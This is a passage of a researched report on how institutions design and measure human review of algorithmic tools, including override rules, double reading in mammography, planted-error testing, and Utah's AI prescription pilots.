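Explanations can also prompt people to override a tool for reasons other than accuracy. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI penalised female or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. Many people would approve of those overrides, but some of the overrides would count as mistakes in an audit that measured only repayment.

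When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. If a bank puts explanations behind an optional button, some officers will probably not click it, particularly if their pay depends on results.

### Prompts that force deliberation

Some designs interrupt the reviewer to make quick agreement harder. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of these "cognitive forcing functions" in an online experiment with 199 people. One made participants wait for the AI's advice, another showed it only on request, and the third made them decide before seeing it. Participants using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation.

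People gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed demanding thought. An employer could end up with a prompt that staff dislike and that mainly improves the decisions of those already inclined to think hard.

A 30-second wait also adds up to more than eight hours over 1,000 cases, and staff can spend it answering email. A prompt that appears on every case may become as easy to ignore as the drug alerts that doctors click through.

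Lu's research summary describes two later field experiments in microlending that tested prompts with working evaluators. One prompt asked evaluators to consider the applicant's perspective and circumstances, and led to more careful deliberation and more accurate decisions. The other told evaluators that they were the primary authority, and led them to process information more deeply and feel more responsible. Their decisions did not get worse, but Lu reports no improvement either. This second result suggests that how engaged reviewers feel is a poor measure of how well a prompt works. Both papers were still under review.

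### Defaults that take effort to reject

An institution can let the tool's recommendation stand unless the reviewer writes a reason or gets a supervisor's approval. Supporters expect this to filter out weak overrides, since a hunch is hard to defend in writing. The requirement may also deter good overrides, because even a well-founded objection takes extra work.

The table shows how these effects would differ for a reviewer who starts with 100 overrides, 60 of them correct. The tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases.

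| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 60 | 40 | 920 |
| Approval filters out weak overrides | 55 | 10 | 945 |
| Approval deters half of all overrides | 30 | 20 | 910 |

Deterring overrides lowers accuracy here because the reviewer's overrides were mostly right, but it would raise accuracy for a reviewer whose overrides were mostly wrong, which Angelova and colleagues found was the case for most bail judges. An approval rule can therefore improve an institution's results while making its reviewers less able to stop an error.

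Allegheny County's records contain signs of both effects. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a report with the mandatory label, and they rejected mistaken labels only somewhat more often than labels in general, which suggests weak filtering at best. The extra work also discouraged some screeners from disagreeing. The improvements that Rittenhouse and colleagues found do not test the approval rule on its own, because the tool and its defaults were introduced together.

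A weak requirement may have little effect of either kind. Kentucky's judges could reject the default with only a few words, and the median judge did so in most cases. A stricter requirement encourages evasion, as Riley found among Virginia's pretrial officers.

Costello and colleagues' lending experiment comes closest to a randomized test of how the effort of disagreeing affects reviewers. It added a slider that made adjustments easier. Firms used it, and credit risk fell for the customers about whom the model had the least information. None of these studies compared the same reviewers with and without an approval rule, so nobody can yet say how much such a rule screens out bad overrides and how much it discourages reviewers from disagreeing at all. Requiring a written reason for a random sample of agreements, as well as for overrides, could reduce that discouragement because agreeing would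 no longer always be quicker.

### Selective advice and uncertain cases

Institutions can also withhold the tool's advice in cases where reviewers do better without it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2023), Gali Noti and Yiling Chen built a system that learned when advice was likely to improve a person's decision. In their online experiment on pretrial risk, people did better with it than with advice that followed a fixed schedule. Such a system needs records of past decisions and outcomes to learn where advice helps, and in bail cases selective labels distort those records.

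A second option is to show the advice to one person and hide it from another. Lu's research summary describes an unpublished field experiment in purchasing at a Chinese technology firm. When only managers saw the AI's recommendations, their buyers worked harder. When the buyers saw the recommendations, they relied on them too much, put in less effort and ran up higher costs. A child welfare agency could similarly show the score only to the supervisor, which would keep the screener's opinion independent.

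The most common arrangement is deferral, in which software decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a person. This saves time, but the reviewer may be no better than the tool at the uncertain cases. If the tool is right in 60% of them and the reviewer in 55%, passing them on makes the results worse. At the American car lender that Jansen and colleagues studied, the software outperformed underwriters by the widest margin on risky, complicated loans, the kind that lenders usually refer to people.

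Deferral works better if the institution sends reviewers the cases where they have an advantage over the software, as Alur and colleagues tried to do with chest X-rays. Even then, reviewers catch none of the errors in cases the software decides alone, because they don't see those cases.

Screening programmes have tested related designs, in which the software's score determines how closely people look at a mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that such triage left cancer detection about the same (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07) and cut recalls by 11%. The steady detection rate is less impressive than it looks because each study set its threshold to preserve the programme's usual sensitivity.

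### Two readers and an arbiter

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. When they disagree, a consensus meeting or a third reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reading is most useful when the two readers make different mistakes, and it loses much of its value if one reader's answer influences the other's.

At the rates found in Taib and colleagues' experiment, a radiologist who cannot see the AI's marks would catch 71 of every 100 cancers the AI missed, while one who can see them would catch 39. The researchers chose unusually difficult cases, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary screening.

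The largest randomized test is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10. Radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading.

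*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome. An interval cancer is a cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The interval cancer counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
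|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The workflow with AI required 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did, as the confidence interval extends to 18% higher. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without AI, and some might never have caused harm.

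The radiologists made every recall decision and could overrule the software. They could recall a woman with a low score or refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the trial's interim safety analysis (2023), Kristina Lång and colleagues reported that the radiologists recalled 189 women in this group, of whom 136 had cancer. The AI group then had about 40,000 women, so the top 1% should have contained about 400, and the radiologists apparently recalled fewer than half of them.

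Those rejections show that radiologists used the veto, but not whether they used it for the right women. The veto was also weaker in the other direction, because a radiologist who opened a mammogram with a score of 2 already knew that the software had rated it low risk, and no second radiologist would look at it. Hiding the marks protected the search for suspicious areas in high-scoring images, but showing the score left readers open to the omission errors that Taib and colleagues observed.

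MASAI compared two complete workflows, so it can't separate the effect of hidden marks from that of the score, the instructions or the second reader. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group they would read for. If working with AI had weakened their unaided reading, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect happened in colonoscopy trials, the comparison would overstate the AI's benefit.

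Another design gives the software one of the two votes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram the AI scored above a set level went to the consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had flagged it. This design keeps the radiologists' judgment more independent than MASAI's does. The people at the meeting could dismiss the AI's flag, and mammograms flagged only by a radiologist could also reach the meeting.

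*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI detected at least as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study described in the same review, single radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. The review advises against averaging these studies with MASAI because they asked different questions.

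How disagreements are settled matters as much as the reviewer's independence. In studies where AI replaced one reader, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. The largest increases came from studies that counted a mammogram as positive if either the AI or the human reader did, a rule that lets nobody overrule the software's false alarms.

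Retrospective studies cannot test how arbiters would respond to AI. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* modelled AI as the first reader in one version and the second reader in another. When the AI created a disagreement that no one had originally arbitrated, the researchers simulated a decision using the original arbiters' accuracy. Real arbiters might defer to the AI more or less than to a colleague. The two versions also kept different radiologists' decisions, so they differed in more than reading order.

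England began a larger test on November 23, 2026. *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (CNA, 2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) says it will examine whether software can replace the second human reader. The most useful results on override would be how often the consensus meeting rejects an alarm raised only by the AI, and how many cancers the remaining radiologist finds that the AI missed.

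### Ranking the designs

The table orders the designs by the strength of their evidence, which is different from the size of their benefit.

| Design | Best evidence | Effect on overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | Randomized and paired trials with radiologists | Better detection overall; catch rate for the AI's errors not reported |
| Reasons together with a rich record | Field experiments with loan evaluators | More accurate overrides at about the same rate |
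| Access to the raw record alone | A scoring fault in child welfare; one lending experiment | Helps reviewers catch errors that are visible in the record |
| Defaults that need approval | Field records, with no test of the rule itself | Probably fewer overrides; effect on the catch rate unknown |
| Judgment-first review | One small experiment with professionals; larger studies that combine it with other changes | More overrides of good and bad advice alike |
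| Selective advice or deferral | Mixed field results and an online experiment | Depends on whether reviewers are better in the cases they receive |
| Forced deliberation | An online experiment; unpublished field experiments | Higher catch rate online |
| Reasons with little other information | Mostly online experiments | Fewer overrides of good and bad advice alike |

Only the combination of reasons and a rich record has field evidence that it leads to better-chosen overrides, and that evidence comes from one group of researchers working in microlending. A hospital or court could reasonably copy the design, though the results might not carry over. Judgment-first review ranks lower as a way to improve decisions, but it requires few resources and produces the record an institution needs to find out whether its reviewers add anything.

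Field trials seldom measure the catch rate because researchers can't freely plant errors in the tool's output. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American college, and they point out in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that deliberately showing admissions staff worse scores for some applicants would be unethical. In online experiments, researchers can plant as many errors as they like, but the participants are volunteers with little at stake. To measure its own reviewers' catch rate, an institution has to plant errors in cases where no real applicant or patient can be harmed.

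## Institutional controls on reviewers and tools

Real errors are usually too rare to show how well one reviewer catches them. Suppose a reviewer decides 500 cases a year with a tool that is wrong in 5% of them, or 25 cases. The margin of error on a catch rate *C*, measured on *n* errors, is about 1.96 × √(*C*(1 − *C*) ÷ *n*). If the reviewer catches about 30% of the 25 errors, the margin is 18 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 48%.

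Testing the reviewer on 100 planted errors narrows the margin of error to about 9 points. Adding the 25 real errors would narrow it to about 8, but the institution often can't do this because nobody knows which of the real recommendations were wrong.

Even that may not settle whether the reviewer does more good than harm. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false-override rate. A reviewer who overturns 1.5% of correct recommendations needs a catch rate above 28.5%, and no practical test can tell 28.5% from 30%. Planted errors are better for detecting large differences between reviewers. If one reviewer catches 30% of errors and another 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 27 points with 25 planted errors each, and 13 points with 100 each.

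### Planted errors at airports

Airport baggage screening has used this kind of test the longest. Software called threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who misses the image within a set time gets a message saying so, and that screeners also get a message after spotting the image or raising an alarm when the software had inserted nothing.

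Many countries require airports to use TIP. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. TIP is therefore a rare case in which an institution measures each reviewer's catch rate during ordinary work and acts on the result.

Threat image projection (TIP) is widely used, but the evidence that it measures the right thing is limited. Hofer and Schwaninger advise pooling a screener's results before judging them, for the reason shown in the arithmetic above. The images also vary in difficulty because the software chooses the object and its position at random. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some images look artificial, which could make the test less useful. A screener may learn to spot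 the pasted edge of a gun without getting better at spotting guns. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes the reliability and validity of TIP data as poorly researched.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Adding 100 planted errors to the reviewer's 500 cases would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to 21%. The reviewer would probably become more alert, so the measured catch rate would be higher than the rate in an ordinary year.

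That side effect is good for safety. In the probe-trial experiments, people were better at finding rare real targets when planted ones were scattered through the search task. Follow-up experiments tested whether the benefit extended to targets that look different from the planted ones and whether it depended on the feedback. An institution could therefore plant errors permanently to keep reviewers alert, as the EDPS suggests, but it should expect their performance to slip if it stops.

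### Planted errors in courts, lending, hospitals and child welfare

No court, lender or child welfare agency appears to have published results from planting wrong scores in its reviewers' daily work. Hospitals have come closer. Researchers have given radiologists deliberately wrong AI suggestions in experiments, and Britain's breast screening programme regularly tests its readers on difficult mammograms with known answers. The screening tests measure how well readers find cancer, but not how well they resist software that has missed it. Adding wrong AI marks to some of the images would test both.

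The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, mixes invented cases into its real casework. Its quality staff prepare mock evidence that looks like an ordinary police submission, so analysts don't know which cases are tests. A lender could do the same with invented applicants. A child welfare agency could resubmit a past report with the names changed, although a screener would soon notice if the county had no records on the family. A judge can't hold a hearing for an invented defendant, so courts would have to use paper files in training sessions, where judges know that nobody's freedom is at stake.

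Planted errors must also be verifiable. An agency can delete an earlier investigation from the inputs, as the scoring fault in Allegheny County did by accident, and see whether the screener notices that the score is too low. It can't plant a wrong forecast about a family, because nobody knows what the family will do. The tests are therefore best at measuring whether reviewers catch faulty data, and they show little about whether a loan officer's private information improves the lender's decisions. They must also include enough correct recommendations to measure false overrides, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would score best.

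An institution that can't test each reviewer on 100 planted errors can still measure how well its reviewers perform as a group. If 20 reviewers of similar skill each face 25 planted errors, it can estimate the group's catch rate to within about 4 percentage points. That is enough to decide whether the institution may rely on human review at all, which is more urgent than assessing individual reviewers.

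### Wider discretion for reviewers with good records

Following the tool would improve most bail judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges, so an obvious policy is to let only the best judges override it. This policy has been proposed and simulated, but not tested. In their lending experiment, Costello and colleagues gave extra discretion to firms at random. They showed that discretion can help, but did not test whether past results are a good basis for allocating it.

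It is hard to identify the reviewers who should be allowed to override the tool. Suppose that among 100 reviewers, ten would catch 40% of errors and the other 90 would catch 25%. An institution lets reviewers override the tool if they catch at least ten of the 25 errors they meet in a year. About six of the ten better reviewers would qualify, along with about six of the other 90, so about half of those who qualified would have done so by luck. If each reviewer instead faced 100 planted errors and had to catch at least 35, about nine of the better reviewers would qualify and only one or two of the rest.

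Courts have no such tests, and their estimates for individual judges are imprecise even with hundreds of cases each. Seniority is a poor substitute, because experience did not distinguish the better judges. Banks commonly let senior staff approve larger loans, but a higher lending limit does not show whether someone should overrule a credit score.

A policy that bases discretion on past results also needs a way for reviewers to regain it. A reviewer who can no longer override the tool produces no new overrides to assess, so the institution can keep recording what that reviewer would have decided. It might do better still to vary discretion by type of case, for which there is more data. A supplier could let all its credit managers adjust limits for small private firms, where the extra discretion in the experiment reduced risk, and require approval for the rest.

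### Feedback on overrides

Most reviewers never find out whether their overrides were right. Laboratory participants who learned the outcome after each prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but feedback in a court or an agency would be lopsided. Suppose a judge overrides the tool 60 times, jailing 40 people it recommended releasing and releasing 20 it recommended jailing. If five of the 20 miss court, the judge hears about five mistakes. But the judge hears of no mistakes among the 40 who were jailed, even if 35 of them would have come back to court. A judge who received case-by-case reports of outcomes would therefore learn to release fewer people.

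A fairer report would compare the judge's results with the tool's at the same release rate, as Angelova and colleagues did. It would have to cover a long period and state how uncertain the comparison is. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges who receive such a report make better override decisions.

The closest evidence comes from a randomized trial, published in 2016, on doctors prescribing antibiotics for infections that antibiotics don't treat. Daniella Meeker and colleagues regularly emailed some doctors a comparison of their rate of unnecessary prescriptions with that of the best performers. The emailed doctors' rate fell by about five percentage points more than the rate among doctors who received no intervention. Bail decisions are harder to evaluate this way because reviewers can't use a guideline to determine whether a defendant would have returned to court, as they can to identify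 an unnecessary prescription.

### Pay, liability and workload

Pay and targets affect overrides, although the evidence comes from firms that set or changed them for their own reasons, not from trials. At the Chinese lender, officers who were behind on approvals made worse changes to the software's terms, and counting loan quality in their evaluations had mixed results. A bonus for each error caught would instead push reviewers to object more often, since that is the easiest way to earn it. Any score based on overrides has to subtract the good recommendations that the reviewer rejected.

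Legal liability, like a badly designed bonus, can give reviewers the wrong incentives. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, the share rose to 72.9%. It fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms. A hospital that measures and records how often its tool is wrong therefore gives its doctors some protection when they overrule the tool.

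In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% for one who had read it both before and after. Reading the scan first seems to make a doctor easier to defend, though it may not make the doctor better at spotting the tool's errors.

Caseload limits are common sense, but almost no one has tested whether they improve overrides. The EU lets airport screeners look at X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, yet little is known about how performance changes over such a session, according to the thesis on baggage inspection. The evidence on risk tools is mixed. Officers at the Chinese lender added less value in busy hours, but the experts examining tumour samples abandoned right answers for wrong advice about as often with time pressure as without it. A limit is easiest to justify where a proper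 check takes a known amount of time. If reading a file takes ten minutes, a reviewer with a six-hour day can check 36 cases, so an employer who assigns 200 a day leaves most of them unchecked.

### Practice without the tool

Tools may weaken their users' skills, though this remains uncertain. The usual remedy is regular unaided practice, but for reviewers of risk tools this is still only a proposal. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial removed the AI altogether and found no clear loss of skill, but it did not test whether occasional unaided days protect the skills of doctors who keep using it.

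Aviation has more experience with skills fading under automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' hand control was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map and recognising a failed instrument. For a loan officer, the equivalent mental task would be working out from the accounts whether a business can repay. Practising only the paperwork for a day without software would leave that out.

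Practising without the tool on real cases leads to extra errors when the tool is better. If reviewers are right 95% of the time with the tool and 85% without it, deciding 5% of a 500-case annual workload unaided (25 cases) would add about two or three errors a year. Reviewers can avoid those errors by practising on closed cases with known outcomes, or by recording an unaided decision before they see the tool's score. The second method also gives the institution a regular measure of how accurate its reviewers are without the tool.

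### Utah's AI prescriptions

Some institutions plan to reduce human review as evidence about a tool accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For roughly the next 500, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample of cases.

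Published accounts of Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions differ on how physicians review them. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, says that two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, and that the final sample is 10% of prescriptions each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician and a weekly sample. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

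An older Utah pilot follows the same plan. Software from Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions there since January 2026. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the stages as 250 patients reviewed in real time and 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%.

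The table shows how much such reviews can detect, assuming one prescription per patient and a physician who recognises every error. The third column gives the highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, if the physician found nothing wrong.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Where this size applies | Highest plausible error rate if none found | Chance of finding at least one error if 1 in 100 is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
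|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Acne pilot, first stage | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 250 | Renewal pilot, first stage | 1.2% | 92% | 22% |
| 500 | Acne pilot, second stage | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Renewal pilot, second stage | 0.3% | More than 99% | 63% |

Results from the first 100 patients can show that a tool is often wrong, but they reveal almost nothing about rare, dangerous mistakes, so a target of "zero serious adverse events" in 100 patients is easy to meet. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because few mistakes could do much damage. One harmful error in every 1,000 renewals of heart or blood pressure drugs would matter much more, and if it affected only one class of drug, a sample that pools all classes could miss it for longer.

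The 95% agreement target is also an imprecise test with only 100 cases. A system whose true rate of agreement with physicians was 93% would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. One with a true rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla reports from earlier cases, would have about a 21% chance of failing.

In the final stage, the sample's power to detect errors depends on how many patients sign up. If the software writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians will read 100 of them. If 1% are wrong, ten patients a month will receive a wrong prescription, and the sample will include one of them on average. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4% after a software update, physicians will find an average of four errors a month instead of two. But they would find four or more in about one month in seven even if the rate were still 2%.

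These figures overstate how many errors the sample would find, because physicians don't recognise every error. They review treatments the software has already chosen, which is the situation that produces automation bias. If they catch 40% of the mistakes they review, a 10% sample will find 4% of all mistakes. Using two independent physicians helps only if they form a view before seeing the software's answer. The state treats high agreement as evidence of safety, but agreement would also be high if physicians approved the software's choices without checking them.

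The pilot has other safeguards besides sampling. ABC News reports that a physician will review every case with a side effect or an escalation, and that patients can message a physician at any time. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that patients have weekly check-ins and that those who do not improve go to a clinician. These safeguards should catch treatments that irritate the skin or don't work, but they are less likely to catch a prescription that a patient should never have had if that patient feels fine.

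After the first stage, physicians can still correct the system, but nobody can veto a wrong acne prescription before the patient gets it. According to Nonalgorithmic, under a draft law that Utah's AI office published on November 24, 2026, review would count as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluated the particular output before it reached the patient and could reject it. Sampling, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time would not count. Software without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like the ones these pilots have.

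Utah has so far been slow to relax review in its renewal pilot. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported in November that a practitioner was still authorising every request about ten months after the pilot began. The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months, so unless the state extends it, the pilot may produce little evidence about the effects of relaxing review.

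### Switching off the whole tool

In April 2020 the committee that governed clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital took a sepsis prediction model out of use. The health software company Epic had supplied the model. The pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising spurious alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

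A later study of 24 American hospitals, led by Andrew Wong, found that daily sepsis alerts from the Epic model rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. A nurse could easily miss a change like that. If the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, a nurse with ten patients would go from about one alert to about two, but would already have had two or more on roughly one ordinary day in four or five. A hospital with 1,000 patients would go from 90 alerts to 210, far beyond normal variation.

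The committee also didn't need to know which alerts were wrong. To suspend a tool, a committee only has to recognise that the model no longer behaves as it did when tested. A doctor who overrides an alert has to judge that a particular patient does not have sepsis, perhaps against a model that is usually better at that judgement. The power to suspend a tool can therefore remain useful when case-by-case vetoes are weak. It relies on data from many cases instead of individual skill, and the people who hold it can take a week to decide.

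Monitoring alert counts works best for detecting sudden changes. The sepsis model had also been a weak predictor before the pandemic, but the alert counts did not reveal this because it had been equally weak all along. Overrides can serve as a warning only if someone collects them and looks for a pattern, which nobody did in time during Allegheny County's scoring fault.

Oregon's child welfare agency dropped its screening algorithm in 2022 after questions about racial bias. The state had modelled the tool on one used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In April, the Associated Press reported research showing that the Allegheny tool, in its early years, had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory neglect investigations. Oregon senator Ron Wyden then asked the state agency about racial bias. In May, the agency's deputy director emailed staff that, after "extensive analysis",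 hotline workers would stop using the algorithm at the end of June and move to a different screening process, which the agency expected to reduce disparities.

Outsiders raised the concerns, and managers had the authority to act on them. No public evidence indicates that hotline workers' overrides played a part. The agency did not publish its analysis or explain what disparities it had found, so outsiders cannot check whether the decision was right. The criticism concerned another state's tool, used in Allegheny, which Rittenhouse and colleagues later found had narrowed the racial gap in investigations. A suspension can also be a false override, on a much larger scale, because it discards all of a tool's correct recommendations along with the wrong ones.

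The harm from a mistaken suspension depends on what replaces the tool. Suppose a fault lowers a tool's accuracy from 95% to 90%, and staff alone are right 85% of the time. Switching the tool off would raise the error rate from 10% to 15%, so the institution should repair it while it runs, or suspend it only for the cases the fault affects. If accuracy falls to 70%, the institution should switch the tool off at once, provided that staff can still do the work without it. Unaided practice is partly meant to preserve that ability.

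Members of Utah's medical licensing board were worried about the state's renewal pilot but lacked the authority to stop it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members asked for its immediate suspension. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), describing the board as advisory and keeping for themselves the "absolute authority" to change or cancel the pilot. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program is a doctor and that, according to Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the board, members had learned of the pilot from the news.

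Utah's refusal to stop the pilot was defensible on the evidence available. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the software's disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most, though outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. But officials' main reason for continuing was that a physician reviewed every renewal. That will no longer be true in the pilot's later stages, and the value of the review depends on the share of the software's errors that physicians catch, which the state has not reported.

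Authority over a whole tool can therefore fail in the same way as authority over a case. The office that decides whether to stop the pilot also runs the program that approved it, and may find it awkward to admit a mistake. Setting the conditions for suspension in advance would reduce that pressure. The acne pilot has published targets for moving forward a stage. With an equally specific rule for moving back, physicians, the company and the state would know what has to happen before the software stops prescribing. Utah's draft law would take a step towards this by requiring hospitals to state in writing, for each tool, who may overrule it and who must be told when it fails.
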